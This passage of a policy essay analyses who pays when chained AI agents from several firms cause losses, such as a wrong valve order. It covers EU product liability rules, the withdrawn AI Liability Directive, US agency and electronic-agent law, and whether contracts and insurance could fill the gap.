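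The directive also uses two of the ideas about records. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This is weaker than a presumption against every firm without records, because the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a firm that never logged its agent's messages may have nothing to disclose. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty can still get a presumption, but has to show that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely.

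The rule for distributors is stricter. If a victim can't identify a liable firm within the EU, a distributor has one month to name one, or to name its own supplier, before it becomes liable itself. Each distributor needs to keep a record of only the firm before it, and a victim can follow those names back one at a time. A similar rule for agents would give every operator a reason to record at least the party directly before it in the chain.

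None of this helps the pump company recover its £9,200. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Financial losses that result from such damage, such as wages lost after an injury, also count. Money lost through a bad purchase does not, so the directive doesn't cover the researcher's extra £30 for a hotel either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses it caused.

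Member states also have to pass their own laws to apply the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country changes its law, people there generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have reached further. It would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. Companies could have brought claims, and national law would have decided which kinds of damage counted, so the directive could have covered some purely financial losses. It might still not have helped the pump company much, because buying valves is not a high-risk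 use and the company would have had to show that somebody was at fault.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison supports liability for physical harm, which the revised directive already covers, but it is less useful for an agent that buys the wrong valves. The AI Act does not fill that gap either, since it regulates how firms build and use AI but creates no general right to compensation.

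| Law | Losses it covers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, private property and data, and losses that follow from them | Individuals |
| EU data protection law | Financial and non-financial loss from unlawful processing | Individuals |
| US agency law | Losses from an agent's breach of duty, including purely financial ones | Principals, including companies |
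| US electronic-agent statutes | None directly, since they settle whether a contract is valid | Parties to a contract |

Under American agency law, a computer program can't be an agent, so courts are likely to treat A as a tool of the firm that runs it. The firm itself can be an agent. An agent that exceeds its authority can owe its principal compensation, and one that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If A's firm was the pump company's legal agent and appointed B's firm as a subagent, the pump company could claim its financial loss from A's firm. That is close to the first-deployer rule. But A's firm might reply that it only licensed software, or that B's firm was an independent supplier, and its contract might limit what it owes.

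In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a software company, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling suggests that a software supplier can't always avoid responsibility by blaming its customer, though it concerned the meaning of "agent" in employment law and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

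American statutes on electronic agents allow software to form contracts, but they don't decide which operator must pay for B's mistake. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, nobody can reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound. The pump company therefore can't escape the purchase just because no human agreed to it. A model law from the UN's trade law commission goes a little further. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user of an automated system is responsible unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. C had no reason to suspect a mistake in an ordinary order for pressure valves,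 so the pump company would probably still be bound.

Purely financial loss is the hard case because courts in the United States and England usually don't allow negligence claims for it between parties with no contract. The pump company would struggle to sue C's or D's firm, even with good evidence. Judges fear that one careless act could otherwise create endless claims, whereas physical damage has clearer limits. If B's mistake delays the pumps, the company's customers lose money, then their customers do, and there is no obvious place to stop. Judges also expect businesses to protect themselves by contract, which is harder when an agent picks the other businesses in a few seconds.

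### The case for contract and insurance

One response is to let the firms decide who bears the loss. The pump company knows how badly it needs certified valves, and A's firm knows how often its agent makes mistakes, so the two can agree on a price for the risk. A buyer of office chairs might accept a cheap service with no guarantee, while a hospital might pay more for full cover. Legislators choosing one rule now would be guessing, because no public case yet shows how chains of agents from several firms usually fail. If they made the wrong party pay, they could drive small operators out of business without making agents any safer.

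Insurance would also solve part of the insolvency problem. If A's firm had to carry insurance that paid customers directly, its bankruptcy would not leave the pump company with only 10p in the pound. An insurer could charge less to firms that keep complete logs, set spending limits and check certificates before paying. Those discounts might improve record-keeping faster than a law could.

Experience in online advertising makes this less convincing. Publishers signed contracts with sequential liability clauses, but Collins relays a report that the clauses were easy to overlook because they were usually in a section about fraudulent impressions. One publishing executive told AdExchanger that the clauses were often not worth fighting when little money was at stake. Each publisher's decision was sensible, but together these decisions left the clauses in place for the next bankruptcy.

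Trade insurance did not fill the gap either. Adam Schenkel of the SSP GumGum told AdExchanger that it was expensive, that it often excluded the partners most likely to fail, and that the partners it covered in full were ones like Google that would never go bankrupt. Insurers of AI agents would face another problem, because many agents run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing £9,200. If the failures are independent, it pays about £92,000 in a typical year. If all the failures come from one fault in a shared model, it pays nothing in most years and £9.2 million about once in a hundred. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case and will charge higher premiums as a result.

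Contracts also give a customer only the remedies it thought to ask for, and money may not be enough. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compensation from stopping a harm, correcting it and preventing it from happening again. The pump company still needs 400 certified valves, and B's other customers need somebody to fix B's software. A contract could require A's firm to replace the order and report the fault, but a standard refund clause would do neither.

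For companies like the pump maker, contracts are probably the best place to start, with a default rule that the first deployer pays unless the two sides clearly agree otherwise. A's firm would then have to ask openly for an exemption, and the pump company could demand a lower price in return. The researcher has no such bargaining power, so for purchases like hers the law could forbid the agent's supplier from excluding liability when the agent ignores a clear instruction, much as product liability rules already do for injuries. Even then, her £30 would not justify a lawsuit, so she would need a cheap way to complain and an automatic refund.
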